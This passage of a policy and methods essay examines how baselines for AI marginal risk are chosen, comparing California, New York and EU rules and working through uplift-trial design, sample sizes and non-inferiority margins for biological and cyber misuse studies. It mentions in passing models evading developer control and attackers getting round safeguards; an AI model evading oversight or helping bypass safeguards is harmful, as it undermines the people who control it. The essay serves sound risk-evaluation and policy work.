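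Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, has also argued for rules that apply to everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he proposed principles for legislation. If governments required the same safeguards of every developer and enforced that requirement, no company could cite an unprotected rival as a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

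### The European rail principle

The European transport principle GAMAB also has a moving baseline, because the state of the art changes. But each new system has to be at least as safe as what came before, so the standard can only stay the same or become stricter.

A competitor clause can work the opposite way. Suppose three rail systems cause 1, 2 and 4 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. If the safest counts as the state of the art, GAMAB requires a new system to cause no more than 1. A rule like the AI companies' would let the operator of the safest system relax its precautions until it caused almost 4. Williams and colleagues warn that one careless developer could in this way trigger a sudden "race to the bottom" as others lowered their safeguards to stay competitive.

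Similar reasoning appears in biosecurity. If many laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more may count as relatively low, while work on a new pathogen would be harder to justify. But biosecurity research operates under strict regulatory oversight, whereas an AI company decides for itself when its competitor clause applies.

Strictly applied to AI, GAMAB would have blocked all ten releases in the earlier example unless better safeguards cancelled out each increase. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar-sounding rule that is much easier to satisfy. Developers could commit to safety standards at least as stringent as the industry's current ones, and share enough information for others to do the same. This would stop a race to the bottom, but equal safeguards on a more capable model leave more risk. If safeguards remove 90% of the increase over the internet baseline,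 the first release adds 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.5, and the tenth adds 0.8 instead of 8. The tenth release's remaining increase is 16 times the first's, even though no developer has weakened its safeguards.

### Reporting both baselines

One remedy is for developers to report every result against both a fixed baseline and a current one. For the tenth release, a developer would report that the model raised success by 10% compared with the best available model and by 159% compared with the internet. The 10% would help a regulator estimate what blocking this release could prevent, and the 159% would show how far the danger had grown since the start. On reporting, Alaga and Chen recommend only that developers make clear which baseline they use and be more transparent about risk factors. They also recommend that developers prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes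 unacceptable.

The fixed comparison gets harder to make every year, as people who are used to AI become less willing to work without it and AI-written answers spread through the web. A developer could avoid recruiting an AI-free group by multiplying the results of successive comparisons, but the errors would accumulate. If ten studies each measured a 10% increase with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the total would run from about 2.0 to 3.4 times the original baseline. Real uplift studies are much less precise. Repeating the direct comparison every year or two would be more reliable, even if recruiting the control group were difficult.

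The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed baseline also becomes outdated for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, hospitals may get better at detecting outbreaks, or scientists may publish a dangerous method. Anthropic's 2023 policy sensibly let better defences and newly available information change the baseline, but excluded other companies' language models. The baseline is then today's world without recent AI. An internet-only control group recruited today comes close to this.

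Even with good figures for both baselines, someone has to decide how much total risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that each developer define the maximum risk it will accept and include a safety margin. That works for a single company's models, but no company is responsible for the combined risk from all developers' models. If the limit is a doubling of risk, the eighth release crosses it, and its developer can fairly object that it added only a tenth while seven earlier releases added the rest. The Frontier Model Forum also argues that a fixed standard would handicap any developer whose rivals ignored it, and might be impossible to sustain without industry-wide or international standards. This is a serious objection to one company adopting such a limit alone, and a reason for governments to set one for all developers.

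Blocking the eighth release would still leave the success rate at 9.7%, nearly twice its original level. To bring it below that, governments would need measures that also work against misuse of models already released, such as screening synthetic DNA orders.

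## Which baselines do laws and official guidance set?

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules for developers of the most capable AI models. The rules apply to each developer separately, and none limits the combined risk from all developers' models. Their baselines appear in definitions and exceptions, where a few words can determine whether a developer may disregard help that people could already get from another AI model.

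### Can an AI model be a public source?

California's legislature has passed two bills on catastrophic harm from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter one, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 applies from 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Both bills make an exception for dangerous information that the public can already get, but they differ on whether an AI model counts as a public source.

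The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a "covered model" or a derivative of one. A covered model was, roughly, one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Smaller open-weight models were not covered, so they counted as public sources, like websites and textbooks.

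The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) excludes from "catastrophic risk" any risk from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. It defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general output and wide range of tasks, with no minimum size. A general-purpose language model therefore can't count as a public source for this exclusion, even if it is small and has been publicly downloadable for years.

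SB 53's baseline is roughly the one that an internet-only control group represents. SB 1047's baseline also included every AI model below its threshold for regulation, so it would have risen whenever someone published a better small model. It would also have risen if a state agency had raised the threshold, which was possible from 2027, because the newly exempt models would have counted as public sources. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of "frontier model" every year from 2027. Changing that definition would change which developers have duties but not the baseline, which depends on the separate term "foundation model".

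SB 1047, which was vetoed before any court could interpret it, also had a gap. A copy of a covered model that was given further training counted as a derivative only if that training cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a large open-weight model altered for a few thousand dollars was not a derivative, so a developer could have called it a public source. A regulator could have replied that the copy had still taken over 10²⁶ calculations to train and was therefore a covered model itself.

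### An ordinary person or a similar document

Under SB 1047, information counted as accessible if an ordinary person could reasonably get it, while under SB 53 it counts if substantially similar information is public, regardless of who could find it.

Suppose the information is in a specialist journal that a beginner would neither find nor understand. Under SB 1047, a regulator could have argued that it was not reasonably accessible to an ordinary person. Under SB 53, it counts as public, so the dispute is over whether the model's answer is "substantially similar" to the article. The wording doesn't settle this if the model turned the article into advice for a beginner, with the same facts in a different form. The question matters in practice because novices like those in Zhang and colleagues' control group may not understand what they find.

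SB 53 also doesn't specify whether AI-written web pages count toward the baseline. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a forum, the source is a web page, but the information came from a foundation model. If such pages count, AI models can still raise the baseline indirectly as people publish their output. An AI summary at the top of a search page is an easier case, because a foundation model produces it on the spot.

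### Actions without a baseline

Both exceptions apply only to information. SB 53 covers three things a model might do: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The risk counts if it is foreseeable and material, and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

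A model that breaks into a network by itself does more than provide information, so a developer can't exclude the risk by pointing to hacking manuals on the web. For loss of control, there is little baseline risk without AI to subtract. People attacked computers long before AI, so the legislature could have allowed a comparison for cyberattacks, but it didn't include one in the definition.

SB 53's definition also leaves out cases where a model helps a human hacker, because the model is then acting with oversight. SB 1047 included those cases if the model gave "precise instructions" for attacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A study of how much AI helps hackers would therefore have been relevant to SB 1047, but a test of what the model can do alone is much more useful for SB 53.

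The definitions also have different consequences. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 instead requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

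SB 53 lets a developer choose its own safeguards, and nothing in the text clearly prevents it from choosing weaker ones because a competitor has done so, provided its published framework allows this. The developer would have more trouble defending a report that a model posed no catastrophic risk because open-weight models already gave the same help. Those models don't count as public sources under the statute, which also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

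### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless its whole text was replaced with California's. She and the bill's sponsor agreed to replace much of it and keep several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) for the latter date. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

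New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same thresholds as California, 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the act's focus on "catastrophic risk" as similar to California's, and the act defines a foundation model in nearly the same way. Its baseline is therefore probably also public sources other than foundation models.

A developer shouldn't rely on the resemblance alone, because a few words determine the baseline. If New York's definition had no exception for public information, there would be no baseline to subtract. If the exception referred to "frontier models" instead of "foundation models", smaller open-weight models would count as public sources, as they did in SB 1047.

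New York's act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that will enforce the law and issue rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. If the office's powers extend to the definition of catastrophic risk, it could clarify the comparator without a new statute.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can show that it complies. The Act's duties are binding, but the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. The Code's chapter on safety and security was expected to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement by its drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

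The Act's definition of systemic risk also contains a moving baseline, because the risk has to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As models improve, a once exceptional capability becomes common, and on a literal reading the risk from it stops being "systemic" even though it is as large as before.

The Code limits this effect by listing four risks that a developer must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For weapons and cyberattacks, the risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. The Code doesn't specify whether the barriers must be lower than they were with the internet or than they are with existing models.

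A developer then has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and add a safety margin. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm. These requirements suggest a measure of absolute risk. But the developer writes the tiers itself, and could base a measurable tier on either "helps novices much more than the internet does" or "helps novices much more than existing models do".

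#### Models similar to one already assessed

The Code makes some duties lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

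The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- No other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, would materially raise the risk.

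A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to that report. The developer still has to assess the model before release, but can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that remain appropriate.

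This comparison is safer than comparing a release with whatever is on the market, because someone has usually already accepted the reference model's risk. Risk can still creep up if each new model becomes the reference for the next, but each model must also stay within the developer's tiers, which don't change when the reference model does.

Models on the market before July 2025 are a weaker part of the arrangement, because they can serve as references without ever having passed the Code's assessment. A competitor's closed model will rarely qualify as a reference, since the developer would need details that competitors keep secret. An open-weight model might qualify because anyone can examine its parameters, but the developer would still need enough information about matters such as its safeguards.

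#### Models weaker than an open-weight one

The Code also requires developers to protect their models from theft and unauthorised access, and this requirement has an explicit competitor baseline. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing an exempt model because a more capable one is already freely available.

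The Code exempts a model only if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of an open-weight model, so a model that equals the best open-weight model is not exempt. The Code doesn't specify whether "capabilities" means general ability or each dangerous ability separately, so it's unclear whether a model is exempt when the open-weight model is better overall but worse at virology. Developers are told to interpret the Code's terms in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, which favours checking each ability. If only general ability counted, a developer could leave the world's best virology model unprotected because it was poor at mathematics.

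#### Competitors and safeguards against misuse

Williams and colleagues find that the EU's rules don't make clear whether a developer can use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against misuse, although for security the rules appear to permit the comparison with open-weight models. Their co-author Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, so the ambiguity isn't just an outsider's misreading.

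The drafters exempted weaker models from the security commitment but not from the commitment on safety measures, which suggests that they didn't intend an exemption there. On the other hand, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code suggests that they study the capabilities of other models on the market when they assess that risk. The stricter reading seems better supported, because the tiers have to depend on what the model can do, and a competitor's release doesn't change that. A developer who preferred the looser reading would at least have to justify it to the EU's AI Office, since the Code requires a detailed explanation of why the risks are acceptable.

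### Official guidance

Guidance can recommend a comparator without creating a legal duty. The clearest example is the NTIA's 2024 report on open-weight models, which counts only risk beyond that of existing technologies and models already released. The draft guidance on misuse risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI 800-1, is also voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific assessment, so it can only inform rule-makers. Williams and colleagues cite its 2025 edition as part of the growing interest in marginal risk.

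### One model under each text

Suppose a large company has trained a closed model with well over 10²⁶ calculations. The model gives novices tailored advice about a biological weapon. They couldn't get this advice from a web search, but an open-weight model from last year gives the same advice. In the invented figures from the first section, 5% of attackers succeed with the internet and 8% with the open-weight model. Suppose 8% also succeed with the new model. Out of 1,000 attempts, the new model adds 30 successes compared with the internet and none compared with the open-weight model.

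| Text | Status | Does the new model's advice count as added risk? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No, if the open-weight model is below the threshold and an ordinary person can reasonably use it |
| SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Yes, if the advice is expert-level and could materially contribute to a catastrophe |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Probably yes, on the same conditions |
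| EU Code, safety | Voluntary, under a binding law | The developer must assess the risk; unclear whether it can discount the advice |
| EU Code, security | Voluntary, under a binding law | Yes, unless the new model is inferior to the open-weight one |
| NTIA's test for publishing weights | Advice from 2024 | No |

The answer under SB 1047 is uncertain. An "ordinary person" may be unable to run a large open-weight model, so the result could have depended on whether a website offered the model for free. If the open-weight model was also above the threshold, it would not have counted as a public source. The company would then have had to rely on another exception, for harms that its conduct did not cause or materially enable. A court might have accepted that argument if the attacker would have succeeded anyway.

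The company could make a similar argument under SB 53, claiming that its model doesn't "materially contribute" to an attack that the open-weight model would have made possible. This is harder to defend because the legislature specifically refused to treat foundation models as public sources, and the argument would include them in the baseline anyway.

If the new model were better than the open-weight one, with 10% of attackers succeeding, the answers would change only partly. SB 1047 excluded information piece by piece, so it would exclude the advice that both models gave, but any further advice from the new model would count. Under NTIA's test, the 2-percentage-point increase over the open-weight model would count. Under SB 53, the whole 5-point increase over the internet would be relevant.

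### What a study has to measure

For SB 1047, a useful trial would have given its control group the internet and every AI model below the bill's threshold. A control group with only the internet would have overstated the new model's danger under the bill's definition. The participants would have had to be ordinary people who found and ran the open-weight models themselves, because giving them a working copy would have removed the difficulty that "reasonably" refers to. Researchers would also have needed to know how much computing power each model took to train, which developers may not publish.

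An internet-only control group fits SB 53 much better, especially if the researchers block AI summaries, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial. It can provide evidence that a model contributes materially to what novices achieve, but it can't show that the information isn't public, because novices may fail to find public information. To show that, specialists would have to search the literature and the web, compare what they found with the model's answers, and record which pages were likely to be AI-written. A single good match could bring the information within the exception even if every novice had failed to find it.

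SB 53 also refers to "expert-level assistance", which makes a comparison with human experts relevant. The statute doesn't define the term, so a study should report how the model compares with both average and leading experts.

The EU Code asks for different evidence depending on the claim. To show that a model is similarly safe to a reference model, a developer has to run the same benchmarks on both, and the requirement that *all* the scores be no higher is difficult to meet. Suppose that a model exactly as capable as its reference takes 20 benchmarks, and has a 5% chance on each of exceeding the permitted margin by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that it passes all 20 is:

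*0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%*

The developer could still argue that the increases were minor and made no material difference to the risk, but it would need a reason beyond the scores. Running each benchmark several times would reduce the problem.

To qualify for the security exemption, the developer needs to compare its model directly with one open-weight model that is better at everything relevant. It can't combine one model's lead in biology with another's in hacking, because the exemption requires "at least one model" that is superior.

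To show that a risk is acceptable, the developer may need an uplift trial, which the Code gives as an example of a suitable evaluation. The Code requires evaluations to be rigorous, and suggests that developers demonstrate this with large enough samples and measurements of statistical power. A trial with eight people in each group would probably be too small to meet that standard if the developer wanted to use a null result as evidence of safety. The comparator depends on how the developer has defined its tiers. Until the AI Office clarifies whether the baseline may include competitors' models, a trial that compares the new model only with existing models could turn out to have used the wrong baseline.

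## How should a researcher choose a comparator for a given decision?

The EU's Code of Practice leaves developers to guess which baseline regulators will accept. When no rule settles the question, a researcher can work out the comparator from the decision that the study will inform. The comparator has to represent what would happen if that decision went the other way, which suggests a procedure with six steps:

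1. Name the decision and its alternatives. "Is this model dangerous?" is not a decision, but "Should we publish the weights or only host the model?" is.
2. Name the actor who might cause the harm, including their skills, money and time.
3. Ask what that actor would use if the decision went the other way. That is the comparator.
4. Fix the date of that alternative, since next year's best substitute may be much better than today's.
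5. Choose the outcome, such as completing a laboratory task or breaking into a network.
6. Set the smallest difference in that outcome that would change the decision.

A researcher who starts from a convenient test or an available control group, rather than from the decision, may get a precise answer to a question that nobody has to decide.

Naming the actor also determines whom to recruit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared a pre-release model with internet access on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The researchers set lower and upper limits on who counted as a non-expert. They invited over 7,000 people, vetted the more than 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 usable teams.

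Most studies of AI help with hands-on laboratory work will probably recruit college students, who tend to be motivated and familiar with AI, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). A more varied sample would represent more kinds of attacker but would have to be much larger. If the threat model involves an organisation, the paper recommends studying groups as well as individuals.

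The outcome needs a more specific name than "uplift", such as "the share of novices who grew cells within eight weeks". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the term implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support, and different fields use it for different questions. AI safety researchers usually want to know whether AI help creates risk, while researchers who study work want to know whether people produce more.

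### How small a difference matters?

The last step is the one that studies most often skip. For a regulator who cares only about expected cost, the formulas for marginal risk give a starting point. With *N* attempts a year, harm *H* per success and a restriction that costs *C* a year, the restriction is worthwhile if the model raises the chance of success by more than:

*smallest difference that matters = C ÷ (N × H)*

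Suppose a restriction would cost $200 million a year in lost benefits, attackers make 10 attempts a year, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. The smallest difference in the attackers' success rate that matters is then 2 percentage points. With only one attempt a year, it is 20 points.

These figures are for whole attacks, but a study usually covers only one step. If a tenth of the people who complete that step would succeed at everything else, and the model helps with nothing else, a 2-percentage-point rise in the success rate for whole attacks corresponds to a 20-point rise in the completion rate for that step.

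Nobody knows *N* or *H* well, so the result is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it. Publishing the guesses still helps, because a reader who thinks attacks are ten times as frequent can divide the threshold by ten and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### Three decisions

Applied to three decisions about the same model, the procedure leads to three different comparators.

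| | Publishing the weights | Adding safeguards to a hosted model | Funding the screening of DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | Host the model, or shelve it | Host it without the safeguards | Spend the money on something else |
| Actor | Someone who can run and adapt a large model | Mostly people who use a chatbot in a browser | Anyone who needs to order DNA |
| Comparator | The best open-weight model, plus any access to the hosted version | Whatever blocked users turn to | The same attackers and tools, without screening |
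| Date | From release until an equivalent model appears | Now, with regular repeats | The years in which the screening would operate |
| Outcome | Success with each model after adaptation | Success with and without the safeguards | Successful attacks of any origin |

**Publishing the weights.** The comparator depends on which alternative the developer is considering. Take the invented success rates used before: 5% with the internet, 8% with an existing open-weight model and 10% with the new one. If the developer would otherwise shelve the model, attackers would use the existing one, and publication adds 2 points. If the developer would otherwise host it behind safeguards that half of attackers get round, the success rate without publication is already 9%:

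*0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 8% = 9%*

Publication then adds only 1 point. A developer could make publication look safer by choosing weak safeguards for the hosted alternative, so a report should describe those safeguards too.

**Adding safeguards.** An internet-only control group can tell a developer whether the model would be dangerous without safeguards. Working out how much a particular safeguard is worth takes more information, because blocked users will turn to different things. Suppose that 60% of them go back to the web and 40% switch to the open-weight model. Their success rate is:

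*0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 8% = 6.2%*

A perfect safeguard would therefore prevent 38 successes per 1,000 attempts. Comparing the model only with the internet would have given an estimate of 50, and comparing it only with the open-weight model would have given 20. If half of attackers bypass the safeguard, it would prevent 19.

A trial could measure the mix of alternatives people use when they are blocked from a model by letting participants use anything else they can find, including other companies' models, and recording what they choose. Volunteers may choose differently from criminals, who have more reason to worry about who can read their conversations. A developer can change a hosted model's safeguards at any time, so it can use today's alternatives as the comparator and repeat the comparison when better ones appear.

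When a government is deciding whether to fund screening, the comparator should be a world without the screening but with the same AI tools. The marginal risk of any one model is the wrong quantity, because screening would stop some attackers whichever model they used. Suppose 10% of 1,000 attempts would succeed with the best tools available, and screening would stop half of those. It would then prevent 50 attacks. An analyst who used the internet-only success rate of 5% as the baseline would estimate 25. An analyst who counted only the 2 percentage points that the newest model adds would estimate 10, and might reject a defence worth funding.

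When the decision is whether to build a defence, the baseline's date matters most. A defence that takes three years to build will face the models of three years from now, so a baseline that uses today's tools probably understates its value.

### Placebos and existing drugs

Drug researchers have faced the same choice for much longer and have a standard text on it. *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000) was written for drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States by ICH, then called the International Conference on Harmonisation. It is still the version in effect, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*.

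A drug trial can give its control group a placebo or an "active" comparator, which is usually an existing drug. Comparison with a placebo measures the new drug's whole effect. Comparison with an existing drug measures how much better or worse the new one is, which is often what a doctor needs to know. In a study of AI risk, a control group with only internet access resembles the placebo group, and one with an existing model resembles the active comparator group.

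Uplift trials most closely resemble what ICH calls an add-on study, in which everyone gets the standard treatment and one group also gets the new drug. In most uplift trials, everyone has the internet and one group also has the model. But there is no placebo for the model, so participants know which group they are in, and those without a model may expect to fail and try less hard. When researchers can't hide the treatment, ICH advises them to use objective outcomes and to have people who don't know the group assignments judge the results, as Hong and colleagues did.

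#### Unfair comparisons

A treatment looks better than it is if the comparator is weak. ICH lists several ways to bring this about, and each has an equivalent in AI research:

- **Too low a dose.** A new drug will look good against an old one at an inadequate dose. A new model will likewise look good against an old one that the researchers have not set up properly.
- **The wrong patients.** If many patients have already failed to respond to the old drug, the trial favours the new one. A control group of people who are unusually bad at searching the web would favour the model.
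- **Convenient timing.** In a trial of painkillers after dental treatment, giving most weight to the first readings favours the faster drug. A two-day limit similarly favours a chatbot over a search engine.
- **Controls from outside the trial.** Researchers sometimes compare patients on a new drug with records of earlier patients. ICH says it is well documented that such trials tend to overestimate the drug's benefit, and that untreated patients from the past tend to do worse than the control groups of randomised trials.

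A drug company gains from a weak comparator because it wants to show a large effect. AI developers usually have the opposite commercial incentive. A developer that wants to show its model is harmless gains from a strong comparator, such as a skilled control group or a rival's model without safeguards. A reader should therefore ask what the sponsor hoped to find before deciding whether to look for a comparator that is too weak or too strong.

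### Why the realistic comparator can cost more

The size of a trial depends heavily on its comparator. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²*

Here *p₀* and *p₁* are the success rates in the two groups, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates, as (1.96 + 0.84)². In Hong and colleagues' trial, 6.6% of people with only the internet finished the core tasks. Suppose that a new model doubles that rate to 13.2%, and that existing models already raise it to 10%.

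| Comparator | Success with it | Success with the new model | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6.6% | 13.2% | About 320 |
| Existing models | 10% | 13.2% | About 1,570 |

The gap between the groups falls from 6.6 points to 3.2. The sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap, so the trial has to be almost five times as large. ICH warns of the same problem in drug trials, because two drugs that work differ less from each other than either does from a placebo.

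A trial with existing models as the comparator would thus need about 3,140 people, around twenty times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Even the 527 teams in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* would be too few. They covered four kinds of weapon and three experimental groups, so an even split would put about 44 teams in each group for each weapon. On a pass-or-fail outcome, groups of that size could reliably detect a rise in the pass rate from 10% to about 35%, but not to 13.2%.

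The smaller the difference between two models, the more likely an affordable trial is to miss it. This gives developers a bad reason to choose the more realistic comparator, existing models. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that reports state which effects an uplift experiment can and can't detect, and this is most important when the comparison is with existing models.

Researchers can reduce the cost of trials by measuring a more informative outcome, such as how many steps each person completed. They can also compare models using tests without human participants, and save trials for the comparison with the internet, where the difference is larger.

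#### Pilot studies

The formula also requires a good guess of *p₀*. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming a control-group success rate nearly three times the actual one, and concluded that future studies may need larger pilots or more time for participants to finish.

Small pilots give poor estimates of the success rate when success is rare. If the true rate is 6.6%, a pilot with ten people has about an even chance of producing no successes (0.934¹⁰ ≈ 0.51). If 3 out of 50 people succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%, though that range is still narrow enough to rule out a plan that assumes 40%.

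A pilot for this purpose needs no model group, so its whole budget can go to the comparator. It should use the same kind of novices and the same deadline as the trial.

### Showing that a model adds little

A developer who wants to claim "no meaningful uplift" needs more than a result that isn't statistically significant, because a tiny trial would give that result for almost any model. Medical researchers address the same problem with non-inferiority trials. Before the trial starts, they choose a margin, the largest disadvantage they would accept in the new drug. They can call the drug "non-inferior" only if the confidence interval rules out a disadvantage that large.

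For AI, the claim is that the model doesn't raise success by as much as a chosen margin. The developer can make this claim only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase is below the margin. The natural choice of margin is the smallest difference that would change the decision.

The published counts from Hong and colleagues' trial give a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the effect of models on the share of people who finished the core tasks. The trial would therefore support a claim that models added less than 10 points, but not that they added less than 5. Only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, so an increase of 7 points would more than double the rate.

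Tight margins need very large trials. If the model truly makes no difference and the success rate in both groups is *p*, then the number of people per group for a margin *M* is approximately:

*n ≈ 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ M²*

With *p* at 6.6%, a trial needs about 390 people per group for a margin of 5 percentage points, and about 2,420 for a margin of 2. Registering the margin in advance prevents a developer from choosing one to fit the result of a small trial.

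ICH also limits the margin in a drug trial to the smallest benefit that the old drug reliably has over a placebo, because a larger margin could let a useless drug pass. The AI margin has no such natural limit, so the developer has to justify its size based on the harm that an increase that large would cause.

#### Could the trial have detected help?

Even a narrow confidence interval isn't enough if the trial couldn't have detected a difference. Two drugs will look equally effective in a trial where neither works. Similarly, people with and without a model will perform similarly if the task is impossible for both groups, or if the people with the model hardly use it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, use of the models varied from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image.

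ICH calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". It says a trial meant to show that a drug doesn't cause some side effect should ordinarily include another treatment that does cause it. If patients on that treatment don't get the side effect either, the trial can't show that the new drug doesn't cause it.

An uplift trial could do the same with a group that gets help that ought to work, such as answers from an experienced biologist. This would be acceptable for harmless training tasks like Hong and colleagues'. If novices with a model did no better than those with only the internet, that null result would be far more convincing if the tutored novices did much better, and would mean little if they also failed.

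Most mistakes in a trial hide differences, so researchers who hope to find a difference have more reason to be careful than those who hope to find none. A developer could benefit from bored participants, poor training in how to use the model, or a control group that, as McCaslin and colleagues warn, uses commercial chatbots at home after hours. Sloppy measurement also widens the confidence interval and makes a strict margin harder to meet, which partly offsets this incentive. Still, a claim of no uplift deserves closer checks on how the researchers ran the trial than a claim of large uplift does.

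### Trials with three groups

Researchers can sometimes use both a fixed baseline and a current one. For example, a trial can have one group with only the internet, one with the best existing model and one with the new model. All three groups work on the same task at the same time, so differences in recruitment or scoring can't explain the results.

Adding the fixed baseline makes the trial in the earlier example only about 4% larger. Comparing the two models already requires 1,570 people in each group. With that many people using the new model, the internet-only group needs only about 130 people to detect the difference between 6.6% and 13.2%. ICH likewise suggests that a trial with a placebo and two active drugs can make the active groups larger, to compare the drugs more precisely.

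Reusing the control group's scores from an earlier study as a fixed baseline saves money, but it creates the kind of external control that misleads drug researchers. In the new study, the participants may be more skilled, the graders may be stricter, or the web may have improved. It is safer to rerun the old control condition in each new study, even with a small group.

An old open-weight model would be a useful additional comparator because researchers can keep an exact copy of it for years, while the internet changes every day and a company can retire a hosted model. If each trial included a group using the same 2023 model, researchers could see how much of any change in results between trials came from the participants and the task.

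### When nobody can run the trial

Some actors will never join a study. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the example of the most capable state hackers attacking espionage targets. For such cases, the SaferAI researchers estimate the baseline rather than measure it. They modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to state espionage, and one specialist reviewed the baseline for each.

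Their definition of a world without useful AI is unusually precise. Attackers may have AI, but it can't solve even the easiest of the hacking problems the researchers use to measure AI's effect. This ties the baseline to what AI can do rather than to a date. The data fit the definition less well, because many of the statistics cover the previous two or three years, and GPT-4o could already solve 12.5% of one set of those problems in May 2024. If some attackers were already benefiting from AI, the baseline is too high and the estimated effect of AI is too low.

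Other errors are harder to trace. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often conceal attacks, so the success rate of a typical attempt is largely guesswork. Seeing a finished baseline may have pulled the reviewers' own estimates towards it. For a new type of attack, the baseline number of attempts is zero, so multiplying it by any uplift gives zero.

The researchers then had to estimate the same quantities with AI. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The specialists covered only one of the study's nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts. In the scenario covered by both methods, the specialists' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's, in some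 cases more than ten times as large.

In two of the nine scenarios, the current AI systems appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. The baseline and the estimate with AI should come from the same method, just as two groups in a medical trial should differ only in their treatment. Otherwise, some of the difference between the two estimates comes from the methods.

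The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and that seems right. The structure is still useful, because it links levels of AI ability to levels of risk. An analyst can change the baseline without starting again:

*added risk = estimated risk at the new model's ability − estimated risk at the comparator's ability*

Using the best open-weight model as the comparator estimates the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights, while using a world without useful AI estimates the marginal risk of AI as a whole. The same experts would make both estimates, which removes differences between experts as a source of error.

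The nine models assume that attackers have full access to the AI, because determined people could get round most safeguards at the time. The researchers suggest adding the chance of getting that access as a factor, which would let a developer estimate what a safeguard is worth. The models also leave out defenders' responses, which an analyst deciding whether to fund a defence would have to add.

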